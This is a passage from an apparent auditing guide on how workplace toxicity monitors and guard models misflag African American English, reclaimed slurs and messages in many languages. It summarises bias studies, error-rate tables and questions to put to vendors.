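The bias starts with the choice of posts. Only 0.1% to 3% of tweets are abusive, depending on the kind of abuse, so researchers who need thousands of examples usually search for them by keyword. Davidson and others (2017) built one widely used dataset by starting with terms from Hatebase, a public list of hate terms. *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets* (Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber, 2019) explains that some terms common in AAE appeared on Twitter more often than others on the list, so the search collected too much AAE. Of the 24,783 tweets in the dataset, 77% are labeled "offensive".

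Next, paid annotators read each tweet and label it, usually without knowing who wrote it or to whom. Someone who doesn't speak AAE may take "his ass" for an insult. In the 2017 dataset, the probability that a tweet is in AAE correlates with the label "offensive" at 0.42. In a larger dataset that Founta and others published in 2018, the correlation with "abusive" is 0.35. Nearly half of that dataset's annotators were in Venezuela, and Davidson and colleagues question whether they all understood English well enough for the task.

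The model then learns which words predict the label. When Sap and colleagues trained a simple word-based model on the Founta dataset, the strongest predictors of "hateful" were the singular and plural of the n-word spelled with a final -a, a form that many Black speakers use among themselves without hostility. *Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (2020) points out that a model can learn and even amplify a false association between AAE and abuse from perfectly labelled data. If most of the AAE in the training data is abusive, features of the dialect help the model predict abuse.

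The threshold turns a difference in scores into a difference in flags. Ghimire (2025) compared a classifier's scores for AAE and standard American English tweets at every possible threshold in *How AI Fails*. A larger share of the AAE tweets exceeded the threshold at every setting except the extremes, where the classifier flags everything or nothing. An employer that raises a single threshold for everyone will therefore get fewer flags in both dialects, but the flag rates probably won't be equal.

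### What annotators bring to the label

Sap and colleagues tested whether information about dialect or race changes how annotators judge African American English. They collected five judgements of each of 1,351 tweets under each of three conditions. A control group saw only the text, a second group also saw the tweet's likely dialect, and a third saw the text and the author's likely race.

When asked whether an AAE tweet could offend anyone, the control group answered yes 42.5% of the time, compared with 33.1% for the group told the tweet's dialect and 30.1% for the group told the writer's likely race. Only the information about race significantly changed how often annotators said the tweet offended them personally, reducing "yes" answers from 26.9% to 18.0%.

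The experiment does not isolate the effect of knowing the dialect, because the instructions for both informed groups also told annotators that certain words are harmless in AAE and gave examples. One example, marked as not toxic, used the n-word with a final -a for someone who had phoned the writer three times during a shift. Some annotators may simply have followed these instructions. The result still matters for workplace review, because an investigator who sees a pseudonym and has no guidance on dialect, as can happen in Microsoft's system, is in much the same position as the control group. Hiding the sender's identity may prevent one kind of bias but also remove information the investigator needs to understand the message.

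Annotators' beliefs also affect their labels, though the evidence for AAE is weaker than summaries of it suggest. In *Annotators with Attitudes*, Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) asked 641 Americans to rate 15 posts and then answer questions about their attitudes. People who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs rated anti-Black posts as much less racist, with a correlation of −0.57. They also rated AAE posts as more racist, but the correlation was only 0.09, accounting for less than 1% of the variation. None of the attitudes was significantly associated with how offensive people found the AAE posts.

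A second study used 571 posts and 173 annotators. This time conservative and traditionalist annotators did rate AAE posts as more offensive, though the effects were again small. Unlike the AAE posts in the first study, these could contain swearing. Traditionalists in the first study had rated non-AAE posts with swearing as more offensive, so some of the apparent reaction to AAE may have been a reaction to swearing.

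Contrary to the researchers' expectations, the annotators' race made no significant difference to their ratings of AAE posts in either study. An employer should therefore choose reviewers for their knowledge of the dialect, and not assume from a person's race that they have or lack it.

### How large the gap was

Sap and colleagues' 2019 study also measured how classifiers trained on these labels behave. The results for the 2017 dataset show why an auditor should not rely on overall accuracy:

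| Classifier trained on the 2017 dataset | AAE tweets | White-aligned tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Tweets not labelled offensive that it called offensive | 46.3% | 9.0% |
| Offensive or hateful tweets that it called neither | 1.1% | 7.9% |
| Overall accuracy | 94.3% | 87.5% |

"White-aligned" means that a tweet's wording resembles that of tweets from mostly white neighbourhoods. The classifier was more accurate on AAE tweets than on white-aligned tweets, but it wrongly called AAE tweets offensive five times as often. Annotators had labelled most of the AAE tweets offensive, so a classifier that called nearly all of them offensive usually matched the labels. The gap was similar in the Founta dataset, where 26.0% of AAE tweets and 4.5% of white-aligned tweets were wrongly called abusive. The true gap could be larger, because both comparisons treat the annotators' labels as correct, so a harmless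 AAE tweet that both the annotators and the classifier called offensive counted as a correct flag.

To test whether the problem was limited to one or two datasets, Davidson and colleagues trained the same simple kind of classifier on each of five datasets. They then ran each classifier on samples from 1.1 million tweets by users whose language was mostly Black-aligned and 14.5 million by users whose language was mostly white-aligned.

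| Training dataset | Label | Black-aligned | White-aligned | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waseem and Hovy (2016) | Sexism | 8.3% | 4.8% | 1.7 |
| Waseem (2016) | Sexism | 2.3% | 1.2% | 2.0 |
| Davidson and others (2017) | Hate | 4.9% | 1.9% | 2.6 |
| Davidson and others (2017) | Offensive | 17.3% | 6.5% | 2.7 |
| Golbeck and others (2017) | Harassment | 3.2% | 2.3% | 1.4 |
| Founta and others (2018) | Hate | 11.1% | 6.1% | 1.8 |
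| Founta and others (2018) | Abusive | 17.8% | 8.0% | 2.2 |

The classifier trained on the Waseem and Hovy dataset labeled white-aligned tweets as racist significantly more often than Black-aligned ones. This was the only significant difference in that direction, and the classifier gave the label to at most 0.3% of either group's tweets. Waseem had recruited feminist and anti-racism activists as annotators, but the resulting classifier still labeled Black-aligned tweets as sexist about twice as often as white-aligned ones. Nobody had checked which of the millions of tweets were abusive, so these percentages don't show how often tweets were flagged wrongly.

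Ghimire's more recent test found the same pattern in toxic-bert, a publicly available classifier that learned from online comments. It compared 10,000 AAE tweets with 10,000 in standard American English:

| Average score | AAE | Standard American English | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 0.279 | 0.148 | 1.9 |
| Obscene | 0.186 | 0.077 | 2.4 |
| Insult | 0.117 | 0.043 | 2.7 |
| Identity hate | 0.046 | 0.005 | 8.7 |
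| Threat | 0.008 | 0.006 | 1.3 |

Ghimire gives the ratios for toxicity and identity hate as 1.8 and 8.8. The second is less alarming than its size suggests, because it compares two very low averages and few employers would set a threshold near 0.046. The median toxicity score for AAE was also low, at about 0.05, so a minority of tweets with high scores produced most of the difference in averages. The gap was smallest for threats, so a monitor that flags only threats may treat the two dialects more equally than one that flags general toxicity.

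Ghimire acknowledges that a model inferred the tweets' dialects and that the false-positive comparison assumed every tweet was harmless. The test also did not control for profanity. It shows that the classifier gives AAE tweets higher scores, but not how much of the difference comes from the dialect itself.

### Location, swearing and tweets

The usual method of finding AAE tweets comes from Blodgett and colleagues, who matched tweets to census data on the neighbourhoods they came from, identified words associated with each racial group, and trained a model to estimate how closely any tweet resembled each group's language. The model can assign a high probability on very little evidence. In Ghimire's sample, it gave "Smh" ("shaking my head") a 90% probability of being AAE. It may also identify AAE by the same words that a toxicity classifier treats as abusive, which would exaggerate the gap.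 *Handling Bias in Toxic Speech Detection* (2022), a survey, calls recognising dialect from text "tricky and contended" and warns that it can act as a proxy for race.

Sap and colleagues' 2019 study tested classifiers on tweets from 4,132 people who had reported their own race, as well as on tweets whose dialect the researchers inferred from the text. The classifier trained on the 2017 dataset gave Black authors' tweets an average probability of 20.0% of being offensive, compared with 13.5% for white authors' tweets. The ratio was 1.5, compared with 2.1 when the researchers inferred dialect, so the gap does not depend entirely on dialect inference. Inference may have exaggerated the gap, but the ratio could also be lower because many Black authors write some or all of their tweets in standard English.

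Differences in swearing are harder to rule out as an explanation for the higher flagging rates. The n-word with a final -a was 15 times as common in the Black-aligned tweets that Davidson and colleagues studied as in the white-aligned ones, and "bitch" was more than three times as common. Davidson and colleagues therefore ran a second test that compared only tweets containing the same word. Most gaps shrank and some reversed. Among tweets with "bitch", the classifier trained on the Founta dataset still labeled 7.4% of Black-aligned tweets hateful, compared with 2.7% of white-aligned ones.

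That result is weaker evidence about a workplace monitor than it seems, because the same classifier called nearly all the remaining tweets abusive. It put more than 99% of both groups' tweets in one category or the other. If an employer sends both categories to the same queue, the gap for tweets with this word disappears, and any remaining difference comes from how often each group uses the word. The classifiers trained on Waseem's and Golbeck's data did not flag everything, and they still showed some gaps. The Waseem classifier called 34.9% of Black-aligned tweets with "bitch" sexist, compared with 29.0% of white-aligned ones.

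Two other analyses suggest that a few swear words do not fully explain the gap. Sap and colleagues removed all tweets containing a particular word, one word at a time, and almost all the correlations between AAE and the labels held. The exception was the "hateful" label in the Founta dataset, whose correlation with AAE fell from 0.14 to 0.05 when they removed tweets containing the n-word with a final -a. Resende (2024), in *A Comprehensive View of the Biases of Toxicity and Sentiment Analysis Methods*, tested six tools with statistical controls for grammar, word categories and meaning, and still found bias in most of them.

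Suppose a monitor flags 2% of harmless messages without swearing and 60% of harmless messages with it, whatever the dialect. If one group swears in 2% of its messages and another in 6%, the monitor will flag 3.2% of the first group's harmless messages and 5.5% of the second's, even though swear words are the only part of the dialect it reacts to. If the employer's policy forbids only harassment, these are false flags and the monitor is at fault. If the policy forbids all swearing, most of the flags are correct, and the fairness question is whether the employer needs that rule.

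Workers also write differently on Twitter than they do at work. Someone who speaks AAE with friends may use standard English with a manager, and few people swear as freely in a company chat. Resende's data included two sets of spoken interviews as well as posts from Twitter and YouTube, so the evidence of bias does not come only from social media, though interviews differ from workplace chat too. An employer should not expect the 46.3% false-flag rate from Sap and colleagues' test, which used a dataset that researchers built by searching for hate terms. These studies give good reason to test a monitor for this failure, but estimating how often it happens at work requires a test on workplace messages.

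### What a matched pair shows

Matched pairs avoid the need to infer anyone's dialect, and they can separate dialect grammar from swearing. The following four messages have the same meaning:

| | Without swearing | With swearing |
|---|---|---|
| Standard English | She isn't telling anybody anything about the rota | She isn't telling anybody shit about the rota |
| AAE | She ain't telling nobody nothing about the rota | She ain't telling nobody shit about the rota |

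If the monitor flags both messages on the right and neither on the left, it is reacting to the swearing. If it flags only the AAE message on the left, swearing cannot be the reason. The tester also needs pairs such as "him" and "his ass", in which the dialect expression looks like profanity. It is best to report these pairs separately, because they test whether the monitor interprets the dialect's vocabulary correctly, while the table above tests its reaction to grammar.

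Tests that use software to convert text between standard English and AAE can give misleading results. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 reward models, which score a chatbot's possible replies during training. When software converted standard English into AAE, all 17 models preferred the standard version, most of them strongly. When people translated real AAE texts into standard English, only six models significantly preferred the standard version, while nine preferred the AAE. The two sets of texts also differed in other ways, but the models may have been reacting partly to awkward English, since AAE speakers rated the software's conversions only 3 out of 5 for naturalness.

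Software that converts text to AAE can also change its meaning. *Disparities in LLM Reasoning Accuracy and Explanations* (2025) found no difference in meaning in 93.7% of converted question pairs. That is a good result for automatic conversion, but at that rate a test of 400 pairs would include about 25 faulty ones. A gap between dialects could easily depend on fewer pairs than that, so AAE speakers should check every pair before the test.

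To work out how many extra flags a group receives, the employer needs an estimate of how often workers use each form, even if the pairs are perfect.

### Reclaimed words and newer models

A reclaimed word is a slur that members of the group it targets now use among themselves, often to express friendship or pride. HateCheck, a public set of test sentences, includes harmless uses of reclaimed slurs and of ordinary profanity. Sabadin and colleagues point out that the four models in its original 2021 test correctly classified only about 18% to 40% of the reclaimed uses, but almost all of the harmless profanity, such as "That's a great fucking idea". Friendly insults may cause similar errors. Another study cited by Sabadin and colleagues found that many prominent drag queens' Twitter accounts scored as more toxic than those of white nationalists, partly because drag queens use mock rudeness to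 build solidarity and cope with hostility.

Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026), in *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, collected 300 posts containing the n-word, "bitch" or an anti-gay slur. They asked 21 members of the affected communities whether a moderation system should report a post if its author belonged to the group, and whether it should if the author did not. Perspective scored the posts with the n-word as if every author were an outsider. Its scores differed from the annotators' answers by an average of 0.14 when the annotators imagined an author who was not Black, and by 0.42 when they imagined a Black author. It scored none of these posts below 0.40.

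The annotators also disagreed about whether and how posts with the n-word reclaimed it. Their agreement was 0.05, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They came from networks of AI researchers, so they don't represent their communities, but their disagreement shows that one Black reviewer cannot determine what all Black workers would accept.

*Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026) tested four general-purpose language models and four moderation systems on the same posts. Perspective performed worse than most of them, so language models have narrowed the gap to some extent. Agreement with the annotators was highest for "bitch". The improvement was smallest for the n-word, where AAE speakers need it most, and almost every system did worse than chance on that word. WildGuard, a guard model, flagged every reclaimed use of all three words, although its developers designed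 it for chatbot requests rather than posts.

The annotators disagreed so much about the n-word that even an excellent model could not have matched their majority view reliably. This explains some of the low agreement with the majority view, but it does not explain why WildGuard flagged posts regardless of how the annotators judged them.

Adding definitions of reclaimed and derogatory use to the instructions helped GPT-4o, Gemma 2 and OpenAI's moderation model, but made Llama 3 and WildChat worse. ShieldGemma, Google's guard model, improved the most after the researchers added a line to its policy stating that reclaimed language is not a violation. But the change lowered its scores for both reclaimed and derogatory posts, so it would probably also miss more abuse. Most of these models date from 2024, and the strongest models of late 2026 may do better. An employer whose monitor runs on a newer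 model should test it on these words before relying on it.

An employer may ban slurs at work, including reclaimed ones, no matter who uses them. Flagging a reclaimed slur as profanity is then correct, but recording it as racial harassment is still false. The test set should therefore record whether the monitor raised a flag and, if so, which category it assigned.

### Other varieties of English

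There is little evidence on other varieties of English. *Handling Bias in Toxic Speech Detection* notes that most work on racial bias concerns AAE. Chance and colleagues' data include one example from British and Australian English, where "fag" can mean a cigarette. Perspective's score for a post about smoking 20 cigarettes at once was 0.70 higher than the share of annotators who would have reported it, even if the author belonged to the group the slur targets. The same kind of classifier could flag a message from a warehouse worker in Leeds who is "nipping out for a fag".

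*Dialect vs Demographics* (Haq and Saldías, 2026) tested how often two language models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 3, refused prompts on sensitive topics, rather than how often they flagged text. The models almost never refused prompts with an instruction in AAE or Singapore English, and they refused these less often than prompts in standard English. Refusals rose when the user wrote in standard English and stated that he was Black. The models' safety training seems to make them respond more to words that name a group than to dialect.

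This is evidence against assuming that every newer model penalises dialect, but it also suggests that a monitor built on such a model might miss abuse written in dialect. The study can't settle either point, because refusing to answer is a different task from flagging a message. Only the instruction was in dialect, and a language model had helped to write it. One of the AAE prompts began "Yo, I'ma need some help wif this", which few people would type to a colleague.

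An employer with staff in Singapore, India or Nigeria will therefore need its own test sentences from local speakers. In Singapore, for example, "die die must finish by Friday" means the work must be finished by Friday at all costs. An auditor should check whether the threat classifier flags it.

### Recognising the failure in a monitor's output

The pattern of errors can help an auditor find the cause:

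| Result of the test | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| In pairs without swearing, the monitor mostly flags the dialect version | It penalises the dialect's grammar or spelling |
| Those pairs match, but it flags "his ass" and not "him" | It doesn't understand the dialect's vocabulary |
| All pairs match, but one group still gets more flags | The group may use flagged words more often, or send more abusive messages |
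| The dialect has more false flags and fewer misses | Its messages score too high overall |
| The dialect has more false flags and more misses | The monitor cannot tell abuse from harmless talk in the dialect |

These explanations are starting points, and if the system provides scores, the auditor should check the explanations against them. In the 2017 dataset, for example, AAE had more false flags and fewer misses, but annotators' mistakes could have produced part of that pattern.

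An auditor can also look for over-flagging in the monitor's existing records. Microsoft's software highlights the trigger words in English messages, so the auditor can count how often each word causes a flag that reviewers later dismiss. If a few dialect expressions account for many of the dismissed flags, the monitor is probably over-flagging dialect.

Dismissed flags don't show all of the monitor's errors, because reviewers who misread the dialect in the same way will uphold the mistaken flags. The auditor should give a random sample of upheld flags, with the surrounding conversation, to people who know the dialect and have not seen the first decision. If they overturn a much larger share of the flags on AAE messages than on standard English ones, the first reviewers have been confirming the monitor's errors.

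## Checking accuracy in each language workers use

When a vendor says a monitor "supports Spanish", it usually means the software accepts Spanish text and returns a result. The claim doesn't include an error rate, and the vendor may have tested only some of the languages it lists, as Microsoft did.

### What a model learns about each language

The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) introduces a family of guard models from Alibaba that support 119 languages and dialects. Of their 1.19 million training examples, 27% are in Chinese and 22% in English, compared with 4.7% in Arabic and 2.7% in Spanish. The report lists 13 languages individually, and all the others together make up 5.6%, which would be about 630 examples per language if spread evenly. But the developers translated their material into only 15 more languages, so many of the 119 probably had almost no examples. In those languages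 the monitor depends on what the underlying language model learned from general text, which may be enough to follow a conversation but not to recognise an insult in it.

Translation fills some of the gap. *PolyGuard* (Kumar, Jain and colleagues, 2025) describes a guard model for 17 languages. Of its 1.91 million training examples, 1.47 million are machine translations from an English dataset. Other models helped label the English text, and the developers copied each label to the translations. People checked 50 examples per language. Their majority verdicts on the English and translated versions almost always matched, so copying the labels seems to have worked in that sample.

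The bigger problem is that threats translated from English show a model how English speakers threaten people, not how speakers of the other language do. Zhao, Chen and colleagues argue in *BabelSafe* (2026) that translation often loses expressions and meanings specific to a language. For example, Muhammad, Abdulmumin and colleagues report in *AfriHate* (2025) that the Hausa word "aboki" means "friend" in northern Nigeria but can be an insult in the south. A model is unlikely to learn this difference from translated English.

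Many tests also rely on machine translation, which can make results look better than they should. *AprielGuard* (2025) tests another guard model in other languages by machine-translating English benchmarks, because good multilingual ones are scarce. *SingGuard* (2026) compares guard models on PolyGuardPrompts, which is machine-translated, and on *RTP-LX* (de Wynter, Watts and colleagues, 2024), a 28-language test set that native speakers translated and adapted. It reports F1, a score from 0 to 100 that combines the share of flags that are correct with the share of harmful messages caught. Many models scored 15 to 35 points lower on RTP-LX. With only its "unsafe" label counted as a flag, the largest Qwen3Guard model scored 84 on PolyGuardPrompts and 52 on RTP-LX.

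Translation probably isn't the only reason for the drop. PolyGuardPrompts contains requests to chatbots, while RTP-LX consists largely of toxic sentences from Reddit. *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026) treats a rude chatbot reply as safe if it gives no harmful help. A guard model with a similar policy would miss insults in every language, including English, if an employer used it to detect harassment.

### One threshold, different scales

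Qwen3Guard labels each text "safe", "controversial" or "unsafe", and the employer decides whether "controversial" counts as a flag. This choice changes how much accuracy differs between languages. On RTP-LX, the largest model's F1 score was 92 in English and 88 in Arabic when both labels counted, but 75 and 44 when only "unsafe" counted. But when Sabadin and colleagues counted both labels, the smallest Qwen3Guard model flagged 78% to 85% of difficult harmless sentences in ten languages.

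Numerical scores can also have a different scale in each language. Sabadin and colleagues tested a toxicity classifier whose typical score for a harmless sentence was 0.03 in French and 0.83 in Portuguese. With a threshold of 0.5 for both, it flagged 42% of harmless French sentences and 58% of harmless Portuguese ones, but missed 54% of hateful sentences in French and only 25% in Portuguese. Using the same threshold for both languages therefore leaves French speakers less protected and puts Portuguese speakers under more suspicion. Tests for the *Aya Model* (2024) similarly found that translations of the same English prompts, selected as non-toxic, consistently scored as more toxic in some languages than in others.

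### Five systems in eleven languages

Sabadin and colleagues ran five systems on HateCheck, which is in English, and Multilingual HateCheck, which covers ten other languages. Native-speaking experts wrote or checked the sentences in both. The test used two kinds of sentence:

- **Harmless contrast cases** (882 to 973 per language) resemble hate speech but are not hateful. They include harmless mentions of a group, non-hateful swearing, negated hate, and replies that quote hate in order to condemn it.
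- **Implicit hate** (138 to 145 per language) attacks a group without using slurs, profanity or explicit insults.

The simplest system was HurtLex, a list of offensive words built largely by translating an Italian source. The others were the toxicity classifier, two sizes of Qwen3Guard and PolyGuard. To save time, the three guard models were tested on a random sample of at least 418 harmless cases in most languages. Each cell in the table below gives the percentage of harmless cases flagged, then the percentage of implicit hate missed. For Qwen3Guard, only "unsafe" counts as a flag.

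| Language | Word list | Toxicity classifier | Qwen3Guard 0.6B | Qwen3Guard 8B | PolyGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 52.7 / 60.7 | 51.8 / 42.1 | 41.3 / 15.0 | 26.2 / 8.6 | 60.7 / 0.7 |
| Mandarin | 41.5 / 54.3 | 61.8 / 18.6 | 40.0 / 27.9 | 23.0 / 24.3 | 61.2 / 5.7 |
| Spanish | 36.5 / 62.9 | 55.7 / 29.3 | 48.9 / 19.3 | 30.5 / 9.3 | 63.5 / 4.3 |
| Italian | 32.5 / 75.0 | 46.5 / 38.6 | 49.0 / 24.3 | 26.1 / 11.4 | 59.1 / 1.4 |
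| Dutch | 30.8 / 67.1 | 39.1 / 37.1 | 45.7 / 25.7 | 25.1 / 10.0 | 58.9 / 2.1 |
| German | 30.6 / 83.4 | 51.8 / 40.0 | 49.9 / 33.1 | 31.0 / 15.9 | 65.4 / 5.5 |
| Portuguese | 29.0 / 75.4 | 57.8 / 24.6 | 43.8 / 28.3 | 25.6 / 12.3 | 63.6 / 3.6 |
| French | 21.1 / 73.6 | 41.9 / 54.3 | 42.0 / 25.0 | 30.3 / 12.1 | 63.0 / 5.0 |
| Polish | 13.6 / 85.0 | 40.7 / 45.7 | 43.5 / 42.1 | 31.1 / 18.6 | 63.9 / 2.9 |
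| Arabic | 4.3 / 100.0 | 43.9 / 51.7 | 43.4 / 49.7 | 28.7 / 63.4 | 69.0 / 15.9 |
| Hindi (romanised) | 0.0 / 100.0 | 57.7 / 18.6 | 22.7 / 72.1 | 19.9 / 77.1 | 56.7 / 40.0 |

The harmless cases are deliberately difficult, so these figures don't estimate how often the systems would err on ordinary work messages. But some of the cases have close equivalents at work. The smaller Qwen3Guard model flagged about 65% of the replies that quoted or referred to hate in order to condemn it. A worker does much the same when she writes to HR, "He told me women like me belong in the kitchen," and a monitor that flags her message puts the victim under suspicion.

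The word list's errors depended mainly on how many of a language's words it contained. It flagged more harmless cases and missed less hate in English and Mandarin than in the other languages, and it caught no implicit hate in Arabic. Adding common words to the English list reduced misses from 61% to 46% but raised false flags from 53% to 70%.

Sabadin and colleagues then compared each system with the native speakers who labelled the cases when researchers built the test suites. They measured people by balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of hateful cases and the share of harmless cases that a person labels correctly. They measured systems by the AUC, except for the word list, which gives no scores. On both measures, 0.5 is no better than chance.

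| Language | Native speakers | Word list | Toxicity classifier | Qwen3Guard 0.6B | Qwen3Guard 8B | PolyGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.99 | 0.43 | 0.52 | 0.73 | 0.84 | 0.87 |
| Italian | 0.96 | 0.46 | 0.56 | 0.65 | 0.83 | 0.80 |
| Polish | 0.95 | 0.51 | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.77 | 0.79 |
| Spanish | 0.93 | 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.82 |
| Portuguese | 0.92 | 0.48 | 0.62 | 0.66 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
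| Hindi (romanised) | 0.92 | 0.50 | 0.64 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| German | 0.91 | 0.43 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| Dutch | 0.90 | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.65 | 0.84 | 0.85 |
| Arabic | 0.86 | 0.48 | 0.56 | 0.55 | 0.59 | 0.59 |
| Mandarin | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.62 | 0.66 | 0.80 | 0.77 |
| French | 0.70 | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.68 | 0.80 | 0.79 |

In 51 of the 55 combinations of system and language, the system did reliably worse than native speakers, by 6 to 55 percentage points. The exceptions were PolyGuard in Dutch and the three guard models in French, where the annotators often disagreed with the official labels. The comparison favours the systems, because AUC does not penalise a badly placed threshold.

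The larger guard models did much better than the small one in nine of the languages, with an average AUC of 0.81 compared with 0.65. They were barely better in Arabic and no better in romanised Hindi. An employer that replaced the small Qwen3Guard model with the larger one would reduce both kinds of error for most of its workers, but would miss even more implicit hate in those two languages.

The researchers work for Tuteliq, a moderation company, but did not test its products. The guard models they tested are meant to judge requests to chatbots under a broad safety policy, and the study used them for a different task. Some of the false flags may reflect this difference in policy rather than a misunderstanding. Policy is a weaker explanation for the differences between languages, since each model applied the same policy to all of them. However, some languages may have had harder cases, because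 the test suites cover the same skills in every language but are not translations of each other.

### Why one error rate is not enough

The Hindi sentences in Multilingual HateCheck are romanised, but the Hindi entries in HurtLex are in Devanagari, the usual Hindi script, so the word list matched nothing. It flagged none of the harmless cases, the best result in the table, but missed all the implicit hate. Qwen3Guard 8B showed the same pattern to a lesser degree. It flagged 19.9% of the harmless cases, fewer than in any other language, but missed 77.1% of the implicit hate. An auditor who looked only at false flags would conclude that both systems treated Hindi speakers best.

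A vendor's claim to support Hindi may apply to only one script. PolyGuard was trained on 17 languages, including Hindi, yet it missed 40% of the implicit hate in romanised Hindi. An employer whose staff write Hindi in both Devanagari and Latin script should test each script separately.

The toxicity classifier missed only 18.6% of the hate speech in romanised Hindi, so the script itself does not make detection impossible. But the classifier caught more hate largely because it flagged more of everything, including 57.7% of the harmless cases, and its AUC was only 0.64.

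Arabic speakers can face high rates of both false alarms and missed abuse. PolyGuard flagged 69.0% of the harmless Arabic cases, its highest rate for any language. It also missed 15.9% of the implicit hate, nearly three times its rate in any other language except romanised Hindi. A worker who writes in Arabic could therefore come under suspicion for harmless messages and go unprotected when a colleague abuses her. Changing the threshold would reduce one type of error but increase the other.

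The evidence that PolyGuard misses more hate in Arabic is stronger than the evidence that it flags more harmless text there. It flagged more than half of the harmless cases in every language, and the 12.3-point gap between its highest and lowest rates was no larger than chance would produce. The differences in how much hate it missed were larger than chance would produce, even with Hindi excluded. Native speakers had a balanced accuracy of 0.86 on the Arabic cases, so the sentences weren't too ambiguous to judge.

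### Results from Asia, Africa and 28 other test languages

None of the eleven languages in that test is among the world's poorly documented ones, and several that matter to employers are missing. Ng, Kumaresan and colleagues (2026), in *SEAHateCheck*, built a similar suite for four Southeast Asian languages. People edited machine translations of English templates with advice from local experts, and native speakers checked the resulting sentences. F1 scores varied by language and by model:

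| Model | Indonesian | Tagalog | Thai | Vietnamese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 (OpenAI) | 89.0 | 82.6 | 80.2 | 87.6 |
| Gemini (Google) | 84.6 | 78.5 | 76.5 | 79.8 |
| SeaLion (built for the region) | 72.1 | 58.4 | 70.5 | 74.4 |
| Pangea (multilingual) | 68.3 | 53.8 | 57.1 | 73.9 |

Ng and colleagues found that Tagalog was the hardest language for SeaLion and Pangea, but Thai was the hardest for o3 and Gemini, although they call Tagalog the hardest language in their summary. Pangea's developers had left Tagalog out of its initial training, which helps explain Pangea's low score in that language. An employer therefore can't assume that one model will handle a language well or badly because another model did.

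The gap between a model's best and worst language was 9 points for o3 and 20 for Pangea. More capable models do not always treat languages less equally, although Sabadin and colleagues' results might suggest that they do. Still, both studies show that the average can improve while a particular language lags behind.

AfriHate contains tweets in 15 African languages, labelled by native speakers. Given 20 labelled examples in its instructions, GPT-4o had average F1 scores ranging from 58 in Hausa to 85 in Swahili. A much smaller model trained on African-language text and thousands of AfriHate tweets scored 82 in Hausa, so a higher score was possible in that language. GPT-4o dates from 2024 and newer models may do better, but the comparison shows how much local data can matter. Muhammad and colleagues advise against using models built on their data to remove posts automatically, and say that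 the people who check the results should be native or near-native speakers.

De Wynter and colleagues ran ten language models on RTP-LX in May 2024. The models generally recognised violence, sexual content and insults, but had trouble with bias and microaggressions, meaning small slights against someone's group. This agrees with the finding that monitors miss implicit hate. At work, a monitor may therefore catch "I'll break your legs" in most languages but miss "Maybe let someone with proper English present to the client".

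A word list caught about 24% of the toxic prompts in RTP-LX, from 10% in Japanese to 46% in Thai, and flagged almost no harmless text. HurtLex, by contrast, flagged 53% of the harmless English cases in HateCheck. Part of the difference comes from the test material, because RTP-LX's harmless text was meant to be as innocuous as possible, while HateCheck's harmless cases resemble hate. A vendor can therefore report a very low false-flag rate by testing its monitor on obviously harmless sentences.

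Ng and colleagues found that, in several languages, models did worst on counter-speech that quotes or mentions hate to condemn it, and often misjudged sentences that negate a hateful statement. They attribute this to the hateful words that such sentences share with real abuse.

### Form and function

Sabadin and colleagues argue that false flags and misses both occur because monitors classify messages by their form (words and phrasing) instead of their function (what the sender is using the message to do). A monitor that associates a slur with hate will flag someone who quotes it in a complaint and miss an attack that contains no slur.

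Sabadin and colleagues point out that an adult grooming a child and an older sister planning a surprise could both write "don't tell your mum about our chats". At work, "Don't mention this to HR" could come from a supervisor threatening someone or from colleagues planning a party for the head of HR. Only the people involved and the surrounding conversation reveal the difference. Threats and demands for secrecy occur in every language, but their wording varies. Sabadin and colleagues therefore predict that a monitor that recognised a message's function would be more consistent across languages.

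The toxicity classifier was worst at separating hate from similar but harmless text in English, even though researchers have the most data for English, so a shortage of data can't be the whole problem. What a model can learn from its training examples also matters. Qwen3Guard's developers paired "How to make a bomb" with "How to make a cake" so that the model would not treat "make" as a sign of danger. But a model could distinguish these requests by the word "bomb" alone. Zhao and colleagues instead wrote harmless requests that keep the dangerous concept but change the purpose, which makes that shortcut less useful.

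The five-system test shows that monitors do worse than people, but not why. A monitor that judged function but was trained on little Arabic would also do badly in Arabic. The harmless and hateful sentences were not matched pairs, so other differences between them may have affected the results. The larger guard models reached AUCs of 0.84 and 0.87 in English, which suggests that they respond to more than individual words in languages they handle well.

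The prediction that function-based monitors would be fairer is untested, and it favours the kind of product the researchers' company develops. The researchers acknowledge that such a monitor would still need good data in each language, that people would still decide what counts as a threat based on their cultural assumptions, and that it would need to analyse more of each conversation. In a workplace, that means more surveillance of everyone, including the workers the change is supposed to protect.

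### What to ask a vendor

Some developers now publish more than an overall score. *HaloGuard 2.0* reports false-flag and miss rates for each group of languages, and *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Moderator* (2026) includes results for individual languages to check whether the totals hide uneven coverage. An employer can reasonably ask any vendor for both error rates in each language its workers use, measured at the threshold the employer will set. It should also ask who wrote the test sentences and in which script.

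Newer models may produce fewer false flags. In the developers' own test, reported in *Exstill* (2026), a new guard model flagged 9.8% of harmless items, compared with 17.8% to 29.2% for three competitors, including two Qwen3Guard models. But the test covered only English, French, Spanish, Portuguese, German and Chinese, so it did not measure false flags in other languages workers may use, such as Arabic, Hindi or Tagalog.

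An accuracy result for one language may not hold for all its dialects. *Dialectal Toxicity Detection* (2025) tested five language models on 60 varieties from ten groups of related languages and found that their toxicity judgements were sensitive to dialect. Accuracy in standard Arabic, for example, does not guarantee accuracy for a worker who writes in Moroccan Arabic.

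## Checking code-switched messages

A monitor that works well in English and in Spanish can still fail on a message that mixes the two. Developers train most multilingual models mainly on texts that each use only one language. The system can also mishandle a code-switched message before the classifier scores it.

### One language label per message

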